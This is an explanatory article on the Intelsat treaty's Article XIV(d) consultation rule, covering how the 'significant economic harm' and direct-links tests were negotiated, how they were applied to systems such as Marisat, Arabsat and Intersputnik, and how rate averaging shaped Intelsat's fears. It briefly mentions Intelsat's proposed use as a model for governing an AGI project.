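# Intelsat's "Significant Economic Harm" Rule Against Competing Satellite Systems

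## Intelsat and the aim of a single world satellite system

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first satellite system to carry telephone calls, telex, data and television around the whole world. States joined it by treaty, and their telephone administrations or companies funded it. It began in 1964 with fourteen members, had 121 by 1991 and became a private company in 2001. Article XIV(d) of its permanent founding treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), obliged members to consult the organization before using anyone else's satellites for international public traffic, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat's own system. The rule has recently drawn interest outside telecommunications because Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International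 AGI Governance* (2025) proposed early Intelsat as one model for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

To understand what the rule protected, readers need to know how the satellites worked, who paid for them, and why the founders wanted only one system.

### Three satellites for the whole world

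A communications satellite receives a signal from a dish antenna on the ground, called an earth station, and retransmits it to another earth station, perhaps across an ocean. The satellites and the equipment that tracks and controls them make up what the treaty calls the "space segment". Intelsat owned the space segment, while its members owned and operated their own earth stations.

The number of satellites a world system needs depends on their altitude. A low satellite crosses the sky quickly, so an earth station has to follow it and then switch to the next one. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz 1986), before 1965 the system might have needed twenty to fifty low satellites, a large network of earth stations and a good deal of shared scheduling. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 22,300 miles above the equator, circles at the rate the Earth turns, so it appears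 motionless from the ground and a dish can stay pointed at one spot in the sky. Each satellite's signal reaches more than a third of the Earth's surface, and three satellites spaced around the equator cover nearly all the inhabited world. In 1945 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described the advantages of relaying messages from space. Intelsat launched its first geostationary satellite, Early Bird, in 1965, and by 1969 it had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans.

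### Why the United States wanted one system

The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and the United States wanted to respond. It trailed in the space race overall but led in communications satellites, so a working world system promised a quick success. The system also promised influence in states emerging from colonial rule, where the supplier of telephone and television links could expect some say over what people heard and watched. Kenny Grosselin, in an article on satellites and American strategy, argues that three administrations put cooperation with such countries ahead of short-term profit. According to Forethought, American officials expected that if the matter were left to the market, the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly system that served only developed countries.

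Sharing the cost with foreign partners was another motive, though perhaps a weaker one than people said at the time. Hadar (1991), in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System under the INTELSAT Agreements*, cites a report to President Kennedy according to which the investment was beyond even the largest private firms. Yet Comsat, the American company in the venture, raised $200 million when it first sold shares, and investors asked for more than it had to sell. It was prepared to pay for the entire system itself if necessary.

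American officials also made an economic argument. They believed that satellite communication was a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more. Nearly all the cost of a satellite is in building and launching it, so a half-empty satellite costs about as much as a full one. An American paper of October 1967, in the collection *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, presented the case to Intelsat's governing committee. It argued that every state wanted service at the lowest possible cost, which meant no needless duplication of facilities, and the most direct route to every other state. Radio frequencies and positions in geostationary orbit were also scarce, and satellites could interfere with one another.

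Part of this argument had already weakened by the time the Americans made it. A system of many low-orbit satellites would have required worldwide financing and scheduling, but a system of three geostationary satellites did not. Schwartz suggests that after Early Bird the need for a single system may have shifted from a technical one to an economic one. The economic need depends on how much traffic there is. A second owner is wasteful when the calls across an ocean only half fill one satellite, but when they fill six, it is much less obvious that all six need the same owner. Frequencies and orbital positions require coordination, but that does not by itself require common ownership.

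None of this would have greatly troubled the policymakers if political aims counted for most in the early years, as Judith Kildow concluded in a 1973 study that Hadar quotes. American officials also feared that separate regional systems would restore old spheres of control over communications.

### Comsat and the agreements of 1964

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made it U.S. policy to establish a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", with attention to poorer countries as well as rich ones. The Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private, for-profit company under government supervision. Telephone and telegraph carriers could hold up to half of its shares. They elected six of its fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three.

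Section 102(d) of the Act allowed additional satellite systems if "unique governmental needs" or the national interest required them, so Congress did not give Comsat a permanent monopoly. Military satellites were the obvious case, but Senator Frank Church of Idaho thought an alternative might also be necessary if Comsat charged too much or served too few people. This exception to the single world system became important in the 1980s.

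Comsat first planned to own the whole system and lease channels to other countries one by one. European governments refused. They wanted a share of the investment and engineering work, and they preferred to negotiate as a group. The compromise was two interim agreements, one for governments and one for telecommunications bodies, which opened for signature on 20 August 1964. They set up a joint venture, managed by Comsat, in which each participant owned a share and voted in proportion to it. The United States began with about 61 per cent. According to Forethought, its share of the vote could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but the most important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members.

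Europe accepted these terms because it had no comparable satellites of its own and little time to argue. In return, the terms were only interim, and the members were to negotiate a permanent arrangement at the end of the decade.

### How Intelsat worked after 1973

The permanent treaty entered into force in February 1973. It distinguished between member states, called Parties, and the bodies that invested, called Signatories. A Party could sign for itself or name a public or private telecommunications body to do so. Comsat was the Signatory for the United States. It also stayed on as contractor for technical and operational management for six years, after which Intelsat's own staff took over.

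| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member states | One each; two-thirds majority on matters of substance | General policy, and findings on separate systems under Article XIV(d) |
| Meeting of Signatories | All investors | One each; two-thirds majority on matters of substance | General rules on charges, access and capacity |
| Board of Governors | Larger investors, and smaller ones in groups | Weighted by investment, with a cap of 40 per cent for any governor | Building and running the satellites; advice to the Assembly |
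| Director General | Chief executive | None | Management, under the Board |

Money ruled the Board and sovereign equality ruled the Assembly. In the Assembly the United States had the same single vote as Fiji.

A Signatory's investment share was roughly proportional to its use of the satellites. One that accounted for a tenth of all use by Signatories owned about a tenth of Intelsat, supplied a tenth of the new capital and received a tenth of the returns. Members that used the system little or not at all held a small minimum share. As traffic elsewhere grew, the American share fell from 61 per cent at the start to 23.89 per cent in 1989–90.

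The treaty required Intelsat to charge the same rate to everyone who bought the same type of service, however much they bought and whichever countries they connected. Intelsat set this rate by averaging its costs across the system. Schwartz explains that the purpose was to let a poor country with a few circuits, and no means of launching its own satellite, pay the same per circuit as a large user.

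Suppose, to illustrate rate averaging, that Intelsat has two satellites. One serves a busy ocean crossing, costs $45 million a year and carries 9,000 circuits, or $5,000 a circuit. The other links scattered poorer countries, costs $15 million a year and carries 1,000 circuits, or $15,000 a circuit. A single rate of $6,000 a circuit would recover the full $60 million. Users of the busy crossing would then pay $9 million a year more than their satellite costs, which would cover the shortfall on the other satellite.

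Suppose a competitor offers circuits on the busy crossing for $5,500. Its costs there may well be higher than Intelsat's, but its price is lower because it has no thin routes to support. If it takes 3,000 circuits, Intelsat's costs hardly change, since both satellites are already in orbit, and $60 million spread over the remaining 7,000 circuits comes to about $8,570 each. The rate rises by more than 40 per cent for everybody, including the poor countries that the competitor never approached, and the customers still on the busy crossing have a stronger reason to leave. Intelsat cannot match the competitor's price on that route alone, because the treaty requires one rate.

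This is why Intelsat feared for its busy routes in particular. The example makes Intelsat's case look stronger than it was, though. If traffic grows by 3,000 circuits while the competitor is still building, the satellites fill up again and the rate need not rise. The real tariff also wasn't perfectly flat. Intelsat could set different prices for different types of service, and it gave better terms on long leases of bulk capacity, which suited large users.

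### Owners who were also the customers

Intelsat's main customers were its own Signatories, and it did not sell to the public. In many countries the Signatory was the national telephone monopoly. Contracts for satellite capacity in the 1960s name the British Post Office, the Spanish telephone company and Australia's overseas telecommunications body. Where one organization controlled a country's international calls, it owned part of Intelsat, bought Intelsat's circuits and decided how to route the calls. To win business in such a country, a competitor therefore had to persuade one of Intelsat's owners to buy from it, and could not simply offer callers a lower price.

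Ownership gave a Signatory some reason not to move its traffic to another system, since doing so would take business from a company in which it held shares. But shares were based on use, which weakened this incentive. When a Signatory moved its traffic elsewhere, its share of the investment fell and the remaining members had to make up the difference, so they bore much of the harm.

The United States was a partial exception to this pattern, because Comsat sold its circuits on to carriers such as AT&T, which could also send calls through undersea cables. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, describe a rule that required carriers to activate one satellite circuit for every cable circuit they used. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, also approved charges that let Comsat recover the full cost of its Intelsat operations.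 Rein and Frank judge that such controls "effectively guaranteed" the success of the single system. If so, its early dominance is poor evidence that satellite communication was a natural monopoly, because the system had not faced open competition.

### The attempt to bar rivals

During the 1964 negotiations, the United States proposed that every member promise not to take part in any other commercial satellite system, except to meet unique governmental needs. The Europeans replied that the clause was unnecessary because they had no intention of joining another system, and the Americans withdrew it. Hadar thinks the European reply was rhetorical and was really meant to keep a domestic or regional system possible.

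Accounts differ on what the United States obtained instead. Rein and Frank write that it "essentially achieved" a commitment from all members not to authorize competing systems. Schwartz traces the restriction to oral exchanges between the negotiators, together with a preamble that referred to a single global system. Hadar points out that the operative articles contained no ban, and Europeans read the preamble as a declaration of intent. The evidence seems to support, at most, an oral understanding for a few years.

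The United States also had leverage outside the treaty. *NSAM 338* (1965), a presidential directive that the White House later revised, committed the country to a single global commercial system and stated that it might withhold space technology. In *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*, Rostow (1966) made an offer of help to Europe's rocket programme subject to that directive. The condition mattered because Europe had no rocket of its own that could put a satellite into geostationary orbit.

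European resistance hardened because Intelsat's contracts went largely to American industry and governments disliked depending on an American-managed monopoly for their communications. French and German firms were by then forming consortia to build satellites. The American position had also become harder to defend on principle after the United States itself proposed in 1967 that members could have separate satellites for domestic traffic. It did not change its position on international traffic. When negotiations on the permanent treaty opened in February 1969, the United States had not proposed any provision for regional systems outside Intelsat, according to its position paper on the subject. France led the countries that wanted regional systems permitted after coordination with Intelsat, and Article XIV(d) grew out of that dispute.

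## What Article XIV(d) required and who applied it

### From a ban to a duty to consult

In the 1969 negotiations, the United States again asked for the promise that European governments had refused in 1964. Its draft, which Schwartz quotes, would have had members agree not to "establish, or join in the establishment of, or use" any satellites except Intelsat's for international public traffic. Separate satellites for domestic or specialized traffic would have needed the approval of the Board of Governors, whose decisions the Americans wanted to be binding. Votes on the Board depended on investment, so the largest investor would have had the largest say over who could compete.

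Other delegations proposed compromises between this demand and the French one for regional systems. The Netherlands favored defining the permitted systems by the area they covered, and Japan would accept regional systems that did not compete with Intelsat. In a December 1968 report, Intelsat's interim governing committee recorded a majority for the right to set up domestic or regional satellites after consultation, as Hadar relates. In a passage Schwartz quotes, the same report recorded a majority for a promise not to join any system "in competition with" Intelsat's. The membership as a whole seems to have wanted both, which was possible only if regional satellites stayed off Intelsat's routes. Schwartz thinks the parties to the eventual compromise assumed they would, but the parties never wrote this into the treaty.

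In the autumn of 1969, the United States agreed to accept regional systems if two-thirds of the Assembly of Parties decided that they were technically and economically compatible with Intelsat. This replaced a geographic limit with a test of a system's effects, and the delegates then argued about how large an effect should count. The United States wanted to guard against "economic harm" with no qualifying word, while many other states wanted "substantial" harm. New Zealand suggested "significant", which went into the treaty.

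Nobody seems to have settled what "significant" meant. In a 1985 order (JAXA, the Japanese space agency, publishes extracts), the American regulator called the word a compromise between "substantial" and "any" and found the negotiating history of little help in applying it. The final text was also weaker than the American offer on the Assembly's role. The United States had spoken of systems going ahead if the Assembly approved, but the treaty has the Assembly express its findings "in the form of recommendations".

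France also objected to the word "single" in the preamble, which sets out the aim of a single global system. In February 1970 the Americans replied that the word meant only that there was one global system. They suggested keeping it on the understanding that it did not modify the article on members' rights and obligations. France agreed to keep the word, and the American assurance later weakened Intelsat's position.

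### Who had to consult, about what, and when

The duty arose when "any Party or Signatory or person within the jurisdiction of a Party" planned to use satellites other than Intelsat's for international public traffic. The clause therefore covered private companies from the beginning, but they had to consult Intelsat through their government or Signatory. States outside Intelsat had no such duty. A member that wanted to lease circuits on a non-member's satellite had to consult, because the clause covers plans to "establish, acquire or utilize" a separate system and makes no exception for temporary use.

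The clause applied only to the space segment, so a telephone administration could move its calls to a new undersea cable without consulting Intelsat, even if Intelsat lost as much as it would have to a competing satellite.

Earlier drafts referred to regional services, but the final text used "international" instead. Hadar finds no clear explanation for the change. Intelsat's Director General argued in 1982 that the negotiators meant the broader word to cover regional services, which is surely the natural reading.

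A member had to consult before it established, acquired or used the other system, but the treaty sets no deadline. Richard Colino, then the Director General, proposed one in an August 1984 memorandum. He argued that a member building a new system had to begin the procedure no later than when it prepared its invitation to manufacturers to bid, since it could still change the design then. A member joining an existing system had to finish the procedure while it could still change its plans. In his view, a member broke the treaty if it never started the procedure, started too late to follow the Assembly's advice, or withdrew halfway. Hadar points out that the deadline is still uncertain, because a member needs six months for the Assembly's finding, plus time to prepare the information beforehand and to alter the system afterwards, and nobody knows in advance how long those last two steps will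 take.

The consultation's stated purposes were to "ensure technical compatibility" and to "avoid significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT". The Assembly also had to make a finding on whether the new system would prejudice direct links through Intelsat among all its participants.

Technical compatibility was the least disputed of these. Two satellites close together in orbit can disrupt each other's signals if they use the same frequencies. A member therefore supplied the planned orbital position, frequency bands, antenna patterns and power levels, and the Board's engineers calculated the interference. If it was too high, the engineers met the other system's planners to look for ways to reduce it. The Board set its criteria in 1974 and tightened them in 1977. They were stricter than the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates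 frequencies and orbital positions.

### Lighter duties for other traffic

The economic test applied only to international public services. The neighbouring paragraphs of Article XIV of the 1971 Agreement asked less of members.

| Paragraph | Traffic | Matters examined | Who made the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIV(c) | Domestic public | Technical compatibility | Board of Governors |
| XIV(d) | International public | Technical compatibility, economic harm, direct links | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board |
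| XIV(e) | Specialized, domestic or international | Technical compatibility | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board |
| XIV(g) | Solely for national security | None | Nobody |

A competitor therefore had much to gain from having its service classed as specialized. The treaty's list of public services includes telephony, telex, data, television relayed between earth stations for the public, and circuits leased for any of these purposes. Specialized services are all others, such as radio navigation, weather observation, space research and broadcasting directly to the general public. According to Schwartz, the delegates thought of specialized services as those that telephone administrations did not sell. Because leased circuits were listed as public services, it was hard to argue that a private line for one company was specialized, although two American applicants later tried.

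Under the treaty, a link between two parts of one country counted as international if the high seas or foreign territory lay between them. A call from California to Hawaii, for example, was international.

The defence exemption covers satellites used "solely" for national security, so one also used to sell commercial circuits would not qualify. The treaty does not mention experiments. When France and Germany planned Symphonie, an experimental satellite, the Board decided that members did not have to coordinate experimental satellites under Article XIV. It asked them to do the technical coordination voluntarily and required the full procedure if they later put commercial traffic on the satellite.

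### The procedure

National authorities considered a proposal before it went to Intelsat. In the United States, a would-be competitor applied to the Federal Communications Commission. If the commission agreed, the State Department consulted the telecommunications authority at the other end of the proposed link. Comsat, Intelsat's largest owner, then submitted the plan to Intelsat jointly with the foreign Signatory.

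The submission had to cover:

- when the system would start and how long it would run;
- which services it would offer, and over what area;
- which other members or companies would use it;
- all the traffic it would carry, with a note of any that Intelsat already counted in its own forecasts.

The Director General analysed the likely effects of a member's system and reported to the Board. The treaty had first given the economic analysis to a Secretary General and the technical analysis to Comsat, as management contractor, but the Director General later took over both. If he found harm, he could recommend ways to avoid it. The member bore the burden of proving that its system would cause neither interference nor significant economic harm.

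The Board could ask for more information or send its advice to the Assembly. It tried to act unanimously. If it couldn't, a decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their investment.

The Assembly then made the finding, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. It ordinarily met every two years, but it could hold an extraordinary meeting to meet the six-month deadline in Article XIV(f). In practice the six months began only when Intelsat had all the information it needed, which made delay possible. The Assembly could limit a favourable finding to certain years or services, and a member that wanted to exceed those limits had to coordinate again. If the finding was unfavourable, the Assembly could also propose a way to make the system acceptable.

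The move from the Board to the Assembly, where members had equal votes, shifted power over competitors toward developing countries. By the time of the permanent treaty, they made up most of the membership and had the most to lose if Intelsat's averaged rate went up. A favourable or unfavourable finding required two-thirds of the votes, so just over a third could block either one. Article XIV does not provide for the case in which neither side reaches two-thirds.

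### How the 1977 method measured harm

The treaty does not define economic harm, and the Board did not adopt a method for judging it until 1977. Intelsat projected its costs and charges twice, once with the traffic in question carried on its own existing or planned satellites and once with it carried on the separate system. The difference between the two projections was the main measure of harm. The Board also considered the effect on Intelsat's planning and operations, and on the capital that the other Signatories would have to pay in.

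In the earlier example of rate averaging, a competitor took 3,000 of Intelsat's 10,000 circuits, and the charge per circuit rose from $6,000 to about $8,570. Suppose instead that only 500 of the competitor's 3,000 circuits would otherwise have used Intelsat, and the other 2,500 would have gone over land lines or not existed. Intelsat would then spread its $60 million of costs over 9,500 circuits and charge about $6,316, an increase of roughly 5 per cent. The estimated harm from a competitor of a given size therefore depends on a guess about how much of its traffic Intelsat would otherwise have carried.

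Each Signatory's ownership share depends on its share of use, so a Signatory pays a larger share of investment when others move their traffic elsewhere. A Signatory with 500 of the 10,000 circuits owns 5 per cent of Intelsat and pays $5 million towards a $100 million satellite. If others move 3,000 circuits elsewhere, its 500 circuits become just over 7 per cent of the total, and its contribution to the same satellite rises to about $7.1 million, even though its own use has not changed.

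Much therefore depended on the first projection, in which Intelsat carried the traffic. Schwartz reads the early cases as showing that the Board found no significant harm where land lines would have carried most of the traffic, where Intelsat's satellites could not practically serve the places concerned, or where its service would have cost customers too much. For services that Intelsat was only planning, the Board asked whether demand justified the investment and whether Intelsat would be ready in time. These tests gave Intelsat a weaker claim to protection in markets it served poorly.

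The method could show how much charges would rise, but it set no threshold for a "significant" increase, and the Board could add further factors case by case. Hadar considers the guidelines unsatisfactory for this reason. The United States opposed any fixed numerical rule, arguing that case-by-case assessment left room to consider members' needs as well as Intelsat's. Colino's 1984 proposal for fuller criteria and the American regulator's own 1985 definition of harm both arose from the later dispute over private systems.

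### Direct links between members

Japan proposed the direct-links test in March 1969. Its delegate thought a total ban on regional systems might conflict with the freedom of all nations to use outer space. He also feared that many regional systems would make it harder for countries in different regions to communicate directly. Japan's first version would have barred regional systems from preventing such communication through Intelsat. In the final text, "prejudice" replaced "prevent", and the record contains no explanation for the change.

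Suppose five neighbouring countries share a regional satellite, and only one keeps an earth station pointed at Intelsat. A call from any of the other four to Brazil now goes over the regional satellite to the fifth country, and from there over Intelsat. Intelsat still carries the call across the ocean, so it loses little money. But the four countries can now reach Brazil only through their neighbour, which can charge for the service or refuse it.

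In an August 1984 memorandum, David Leive, Intelsat's legal adviser, used a case of this kind to show that a system could pass the economic test and still fail the direct-links test. He wrote that the clause protected, at a minimum, links between the users of a separate system and everyone else. He thought the words "among all the participants" could also cover links between two users of the same separate system, who should keep Intelsat as an alternative, and even links between members who had nothing to do with that system. He also thought a system could be said to "prejudice" a direct link merely by making it more expensive or more difficult, without making it impossible.

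On that reading, the direct-links test starts to make the economic test redundant. In the example above, a competitor that takes 500 circuits raises Intelsat's charge by 5 per cent. The Assembly might well consider this insignificant, but every direct link through Intelsat would cost 5 per cent more, so the system would still fail the direct-links test. The word "significant", over which the delegates had bargained, would then have no effect. Colino similarly recommended that the direct-links test cover financial as well as operational and technical effects, so that a system could fail it by causing prices to vary.

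Schwartz objects that this makes the economic test redundant. He would use the direct-links test against systems that shut their users off from Intelsat, especially on routes that Intelsat did not yet serve, where the other two tests offered no protection. Leive's limited answer is that the direct-links test probably began partly as an economic one, because early drafts, including Japan's, did not mention economic harm. He acknowledges that the tests might overlap, but concludes that the negotiators must have thought each one necessary because they kept all three. That argument seems to favour Schwartz, whose narrower reading gives each test a separate purpose.

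The question had little practical effect at the time. Hadar reports that the Assembly's findings routinely included the assurance about direct links, but that neither the Board nor the Assembly had directly considered what sort of system would breach it before 1984, and that they gave that question little attention afterwards.

### What a finding obliged a member to do

Intelsat, the United States and the private applicants agreed that the Assembly's findings were not legally binding. The treaty required a member to supply the information and to consult in time. If the member did both and then went ahead despite an unfavourable finding, no provision of Article XIV made that a breach of the treaty.

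In July 1981 James Buckley, an Under Secretary of State, set out the American position in a letter to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. As Schwartz summarizes it, the United States would not be bound by an unfavourable finding if it considered that it had met its obligations in good faith. Intelsat maintained that a member had to consider the recommendation in good faith and explain its reasons if it decided not to follow it. Both positions allow the member to refuse, but they differ over whether it owes the others an explanation and who judges its good faith.

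Colino also made a more ambitious argument from Article XIV(a), which obliges members to exercise their rights in a way that furthers the principles of the preamble. The preamble includes the aim of a single global system, and he suggested that this might forbid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Hadar supports the idea with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the article he cites concerns states that have signed a treaty not yet in force for them, and Intelsat's treaty was already in force for its members. The American assurance of 1970 that "single" did not modify the article on rights and obligations also counts against the argument. It is also hard to see how a separate system could defeat the purpose of a treaty that explicitly provides for separate systems. The argument is stronger against a member that consults only for show, after signing all its contracts.

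Hadar thinks that the findings carried weight even without legal force, because they expressed the collective view of the membership and because members had complied with Intelsat's technical conditions. But that compliance is weak evidence that members would also follow economic findings. Interference damages both satellites, so the owner of the new one has its own reasons to prevent it. Economic harm falls on Intelsat and its other users, while the new system gains the traffic that Intelsat loses. Members had hardly ever had to choose whether to follow an unfavourable economic finding, since Intelsat had made only one by 1991.

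National law could make the consultation harder to avoid. According to a further extract from JAXA, the American regulator's 1985 order granted construction permits but barred any system from being launched or operated until the State Department confirmed that the United States had fulfilled its international obligations. Congress wrote a similar condition into statute. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the government could authorize additional systems only if it had met its obligations under Article XIV(d). An American company therefore could not skip the consultation, but its government could still decide that the treaty required nothing more.

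### Arbitration and expulsion

A member or Intelsat could take a legal dispute to arbitration if negotiation failed within a reasonable time. Each side named one arbitrator, and these two chose a president from a standing panel of eleven legal experts selected by the Assembly. If one side refused to take part, the chairman of the panel would name its arbitrator so that the refusal could not stall the case. The tribunal could indicate provisional measures while it deliberated, and its decision was binding.

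Arbitration gave Intelsat a remedy against a member that failed to consult, withheld information or applied too late. It would have been much less useful against a member that consulted properly and then ignored the finding, because the tribunal had to follow the treaty and general principles of law, and the treaty called the finding a recommendation. Arbitration could also help the competitor's side. A tribunal could declare an Assembly decision void if the treaty did not authorize it, and that ruling would bind every member.

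As a last resort, the Assembly could expel a Party by deeming it to have withdrawn if it found that the Party had failed to comply with any obligation under the treaty. The Board could suspend the rights of a Signatory that did not remedy a breach within three months of a warning, and the Meeting of Signatories could then remove that Signatory. Like arbitration, these powers applied only to a breach of an obligation, not to disregard for advice.

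Schwartz thought Intelsat was unlikely to expel the United States, because doing so would disrupt world communications and be self-destructive. The American Signatory still held nearly a quarter of the investment at the end of the 1980s, and the remaining members would have had to replace its future contributions. An expelled state might have kept its service, since non-members could buy circuits at the same rates as members. It would have lost its vote and its share of the ownership, but it could have used any satellites it liked without consulting anyone, because Article XIV bound only members. A member could also gain this freedom by withdrawing on three months' notice.

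## Palapa, Arabsat, Intersputnik and satellites shared across borders

Between 1973 and 1982 the Assembly of Parties applied the economic harm test to a few separate systems and each time found no significant harm. These systems carried calls to ships, linked neighbouring countries, or let people abroad receive television that a domestic satellite was transmitting anyway. None was run by a private company competing for calls across the Atlantic. Intelsat's reasons in these cases were the best guide later applicants had to what counted as "significant".

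### Marisat

The United States brought the first case under the test, for Marisat, a separate system of three satellites for communication with ships. According to Comsat, which was Intelsat's largest owner, its subsidiary Comsat General put the system into service in 1976 for the U.S. Navy and commercial shipping.

The Assembly approved the Atlantic and Pacific networks at its first meeting, which Hadar dates to December 1973 and Schwartz to 1974. It said it could not assess the economic effect "with any precision", because Intelsat had no firm plans for how, when or at what price to offer its own maritime service. It concluded that no significant harm "need be expected", and in 1976 it approved a third network over the Indian Ocean.

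On this reasoning, harm meant losing traffic that Intelsat already had or planned to have, so a competitor could not harm it in a market it had no plans for, even one it might want later. Intelsat did later want the maritime market. It added maritime equipment to five of its own satellites, and in March 1981 it leased three of these packages to Inmarsat, the international maritime satellite organization. Inmarsat was also about to take over Marisat's commercial capacity. When the United States asked Intelsat to approve that arrangement in 1982, the Director General accepted it as a stopgap until newer satellites had enough capacity. It is hard to show that the early approval of Marisat harmed Intelsat, since Marisat may have helped build the demand that Intelsat later supplied.

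### Palapa and Arabsat

Palapa began as Indonesia's domestic satellite system, so at first Intelsat examined it only for interference. Indonesia had followed the International Telecommunication Union's procedures and expected no trouble, but Intelsat feared unacceptable interference. According to Hadar, this disagreement led Intelsat to tighten its technical criteria in 1977.

The economic test applied once Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand wanted to use Palapa as well. The Assembly approved the second generation of satellites for this purpose in 1979 and the first generation in 1980. The international traffic would be small, and all of it would begin or end in remote parts of the five countries. The Board of Governors thought that little of it would probably have gone over Intelsat otherwise in the foreseeable future. The American regulator said in its 1985 order, which JAXA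 excerpts, that this was because connecting such places to Intelsat would have been uneconomical. Interference was again the harder problem, and engineers needed a series of meetings to agree on measures against it.

Arabsat was a larger project. The states of the Arab League proposed it in 1979 to carry telephone calls, telex, data and television within and between their countries. Intelsat approved it in 1980, after working out how much traffic it could lose.

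The Arab states already had some terrestrial links with one another, and a project sponsored by the United Nations was due to complete many more in 1983. The Board therefore assumed that most of the traffic would travel by land if Arabsat did not exist. It counted only the remainder, which would still have used Intelsat, as a loss. This came to 219 half circuits in 1983, rising to 467 in 1989.

A half circuit is the link between one country's earth station and the satellite. A telephone call between Cairo and Riyadh needs one at each end, and each country's telecommunications body pays Intelsat for its own. At two per call, 467 half circuits could carry about 233 calls at a time.

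This traffic made up 0.28 per cent of the total Intelsat forecast over the seven years. It was worth about $9 million out of expected revenues of $3,300 million, or roughly $1.3 million a year out of $470 million. The Board advised that this was not significant harm, which seems right.

The weak point is the assumption about the land network, much of which did not yet exist. If it had been several years late, more of Arabsat's traffic would have counted as Intelsat's loss. Intelsat had already accepted a similar argument about land lines for Eutelsat's European satellites in 1979. The argument favours any group of neighbouring countries, because neighbours can usually reach one another by cable or microwave relay.

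### American satellites over Canada and Bermuda

By 1981 American companies wanted to sell service in the parts of neighbouring countries that their domestic satellites already covered. Derrick (1989), in *Competition versus Cooperation*, writes that the Federal Communications Commission would not rule on their requests until the State Department had advised it. In the July 1981 letter, Under Secretary Buckley advised that domestic satellites could serve nearby countries if the applicants proved that Intelsat could not provide the service or that using it would be "clearly uneconomical or impractical".

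That October, the commission conditionally approved two kinds of service, according to a later D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling, *Communications Satellite Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988). One was American television for receive-only dishes in Canada, Central America and the Caribbean, and the other was the extension of private corporate networks to offices in Canada. Intelsat could have carried both, but only with a second satellite and a second transmitting station for signals already within the customer's reach.

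The United States and Canada took their plans to Intelsat in June 1982. They wanted to use eleven American and nine Canadian satellites for three purposes, and the Director General considered each separately:

- For television programmes, Intelsat had no comparable service and no prospect of one through 1987.
- For occasional video links, such as coverage of special events, the competition was with land lines, and the two countries expected little traffic.
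- For business communications, companies would be extending networks they already had, using small dishes on their own premises. Both countries promised that ordinary trunk telephone calls would stay off the satellites.

The Director General treated the traffic as fully international, even though the countries were neighbours with close ties. But he accepted that a common border affects how traffic would flow, and on that basis he found no significant harm.

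Britain made a similar request that month for Bermuda, which wanted to receive television from satellites owned by the American company RCA. Bermuda was too small to pay for an equivalent service through Intelsat. The Director General thought that providing television there made economic sense only as a by-product of a large existing service, and Intelsat had no such service to lose.

The word "uneconomical" later caused difficulty. In 1986 the American regulator approved a plan by Teleport International and American Satellite to lease 400 circuits between the United States and Jamaica so that American firms could employ Jamaican staff for data entry, telemarketing and similar work. The regulator estimated that Intelsat would charge at least $1,560 a month per circuit, while the applicants quoted $575. Intelsat found no significant harm in April 1987, but the D.C. Circuit sent the case back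 to the regulator, partly because the regulator had not explained whether a price difference alone could make Intelsat uneconomical.

The court had identified a real problem, because rate averaging already let competitors undercut Intelsat on routes that were cheap to serve. If a competitor's lower price proves that Intelsat's service is uneconomical, and losing uneconomical service does not count as harm, the test gives Intelsat no protection on those routes. The Jamaican plan's 400 circuits, counted at both ends, were 800 half circuits, well above the 467 that Intelsat expected to lose to all of Arabsat in 1989. The applicants replied that their traffic would be entirely new, which was plausible for traffic from jobs that did not yet exist in Jamaica.

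### Algeria and the sum of small losses

In 1980 Algeria asked to use Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite organization, for telephone calls and television. Soviet and Romanian traffic often travelled through Intelsat, and Algeria wanted a direct link as a backup. It said the link should not affect its existing Intelsat traffic and pointed out that land connections already ran to every Intersputnik member except Cuba. The Board advised that all the traffic Algeria forecast would account for an insignificant share of Intelsat's revenue, and the Assembly approved the request.

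The Director General warned, though, that a loss which looked like "an acceptably small percentage" in one case could become significant if later applicants used it as a precedent. In the long run, the global system might be weaker and its service more expensive than if Intelsat had kept the traffic together. The harm would be cumulative because the losses add up and each approval gives the next applicant an argument.

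Arabsat's figures show how the losses would add up if Intelsat's costs over the seven years stayed at $3,300 million and every new system took $9 million of its revenue, as Arabsat was expected to.

| Systems of Arabsat's size | Revenue lost | Share of the original total | Rise in charges needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | $90 million | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 30 | $270 million | 8.2% | 8.9% |

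Reviewing one system at a time leaves out the figures in the last row. By the thirtieth application, the other twenty-nine systems have already reduced Intelsat's revenue to $3,039 million. The thirtieth would take another $9 million, which is 0.30 per cent of that revenue, compared with 0.27 per cent for the first. A reviewer who judged the first loss insignificant would therefore have to judge the thirtieth insignificant as well.

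A loss of 8.2 per cent might not have been serious. If Intelsat's traffic were growing by 10 per cent a year, thirty Arabsats would take less traffic than it gained in a year, and there were never going to be thirty regional systems of that size. The other cases were mostly much smaller, but there were more of them. By 1986 the American regulator had approved "well over one hundred" applications to serve neighbouring countries from domestic satellites.

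The Assembly resolved in 1980 to consider cumulative impact in future cases, but nobody defined the term. Hadar found only one other early case in which it came up, an informal consultation about a Southeast Asian news service on Palapa. Iraq, Nicaragua, Vietnam and the United States obtained approval to use Intersputnik, followed by Israel in 1987. The Board found that Intelsat could have provided Israel's service and would otherwise have carried the traffic, so the usual grounds for finding no harm did not apply. It still found no significant harm, because the loss over six years came to about $326,000.

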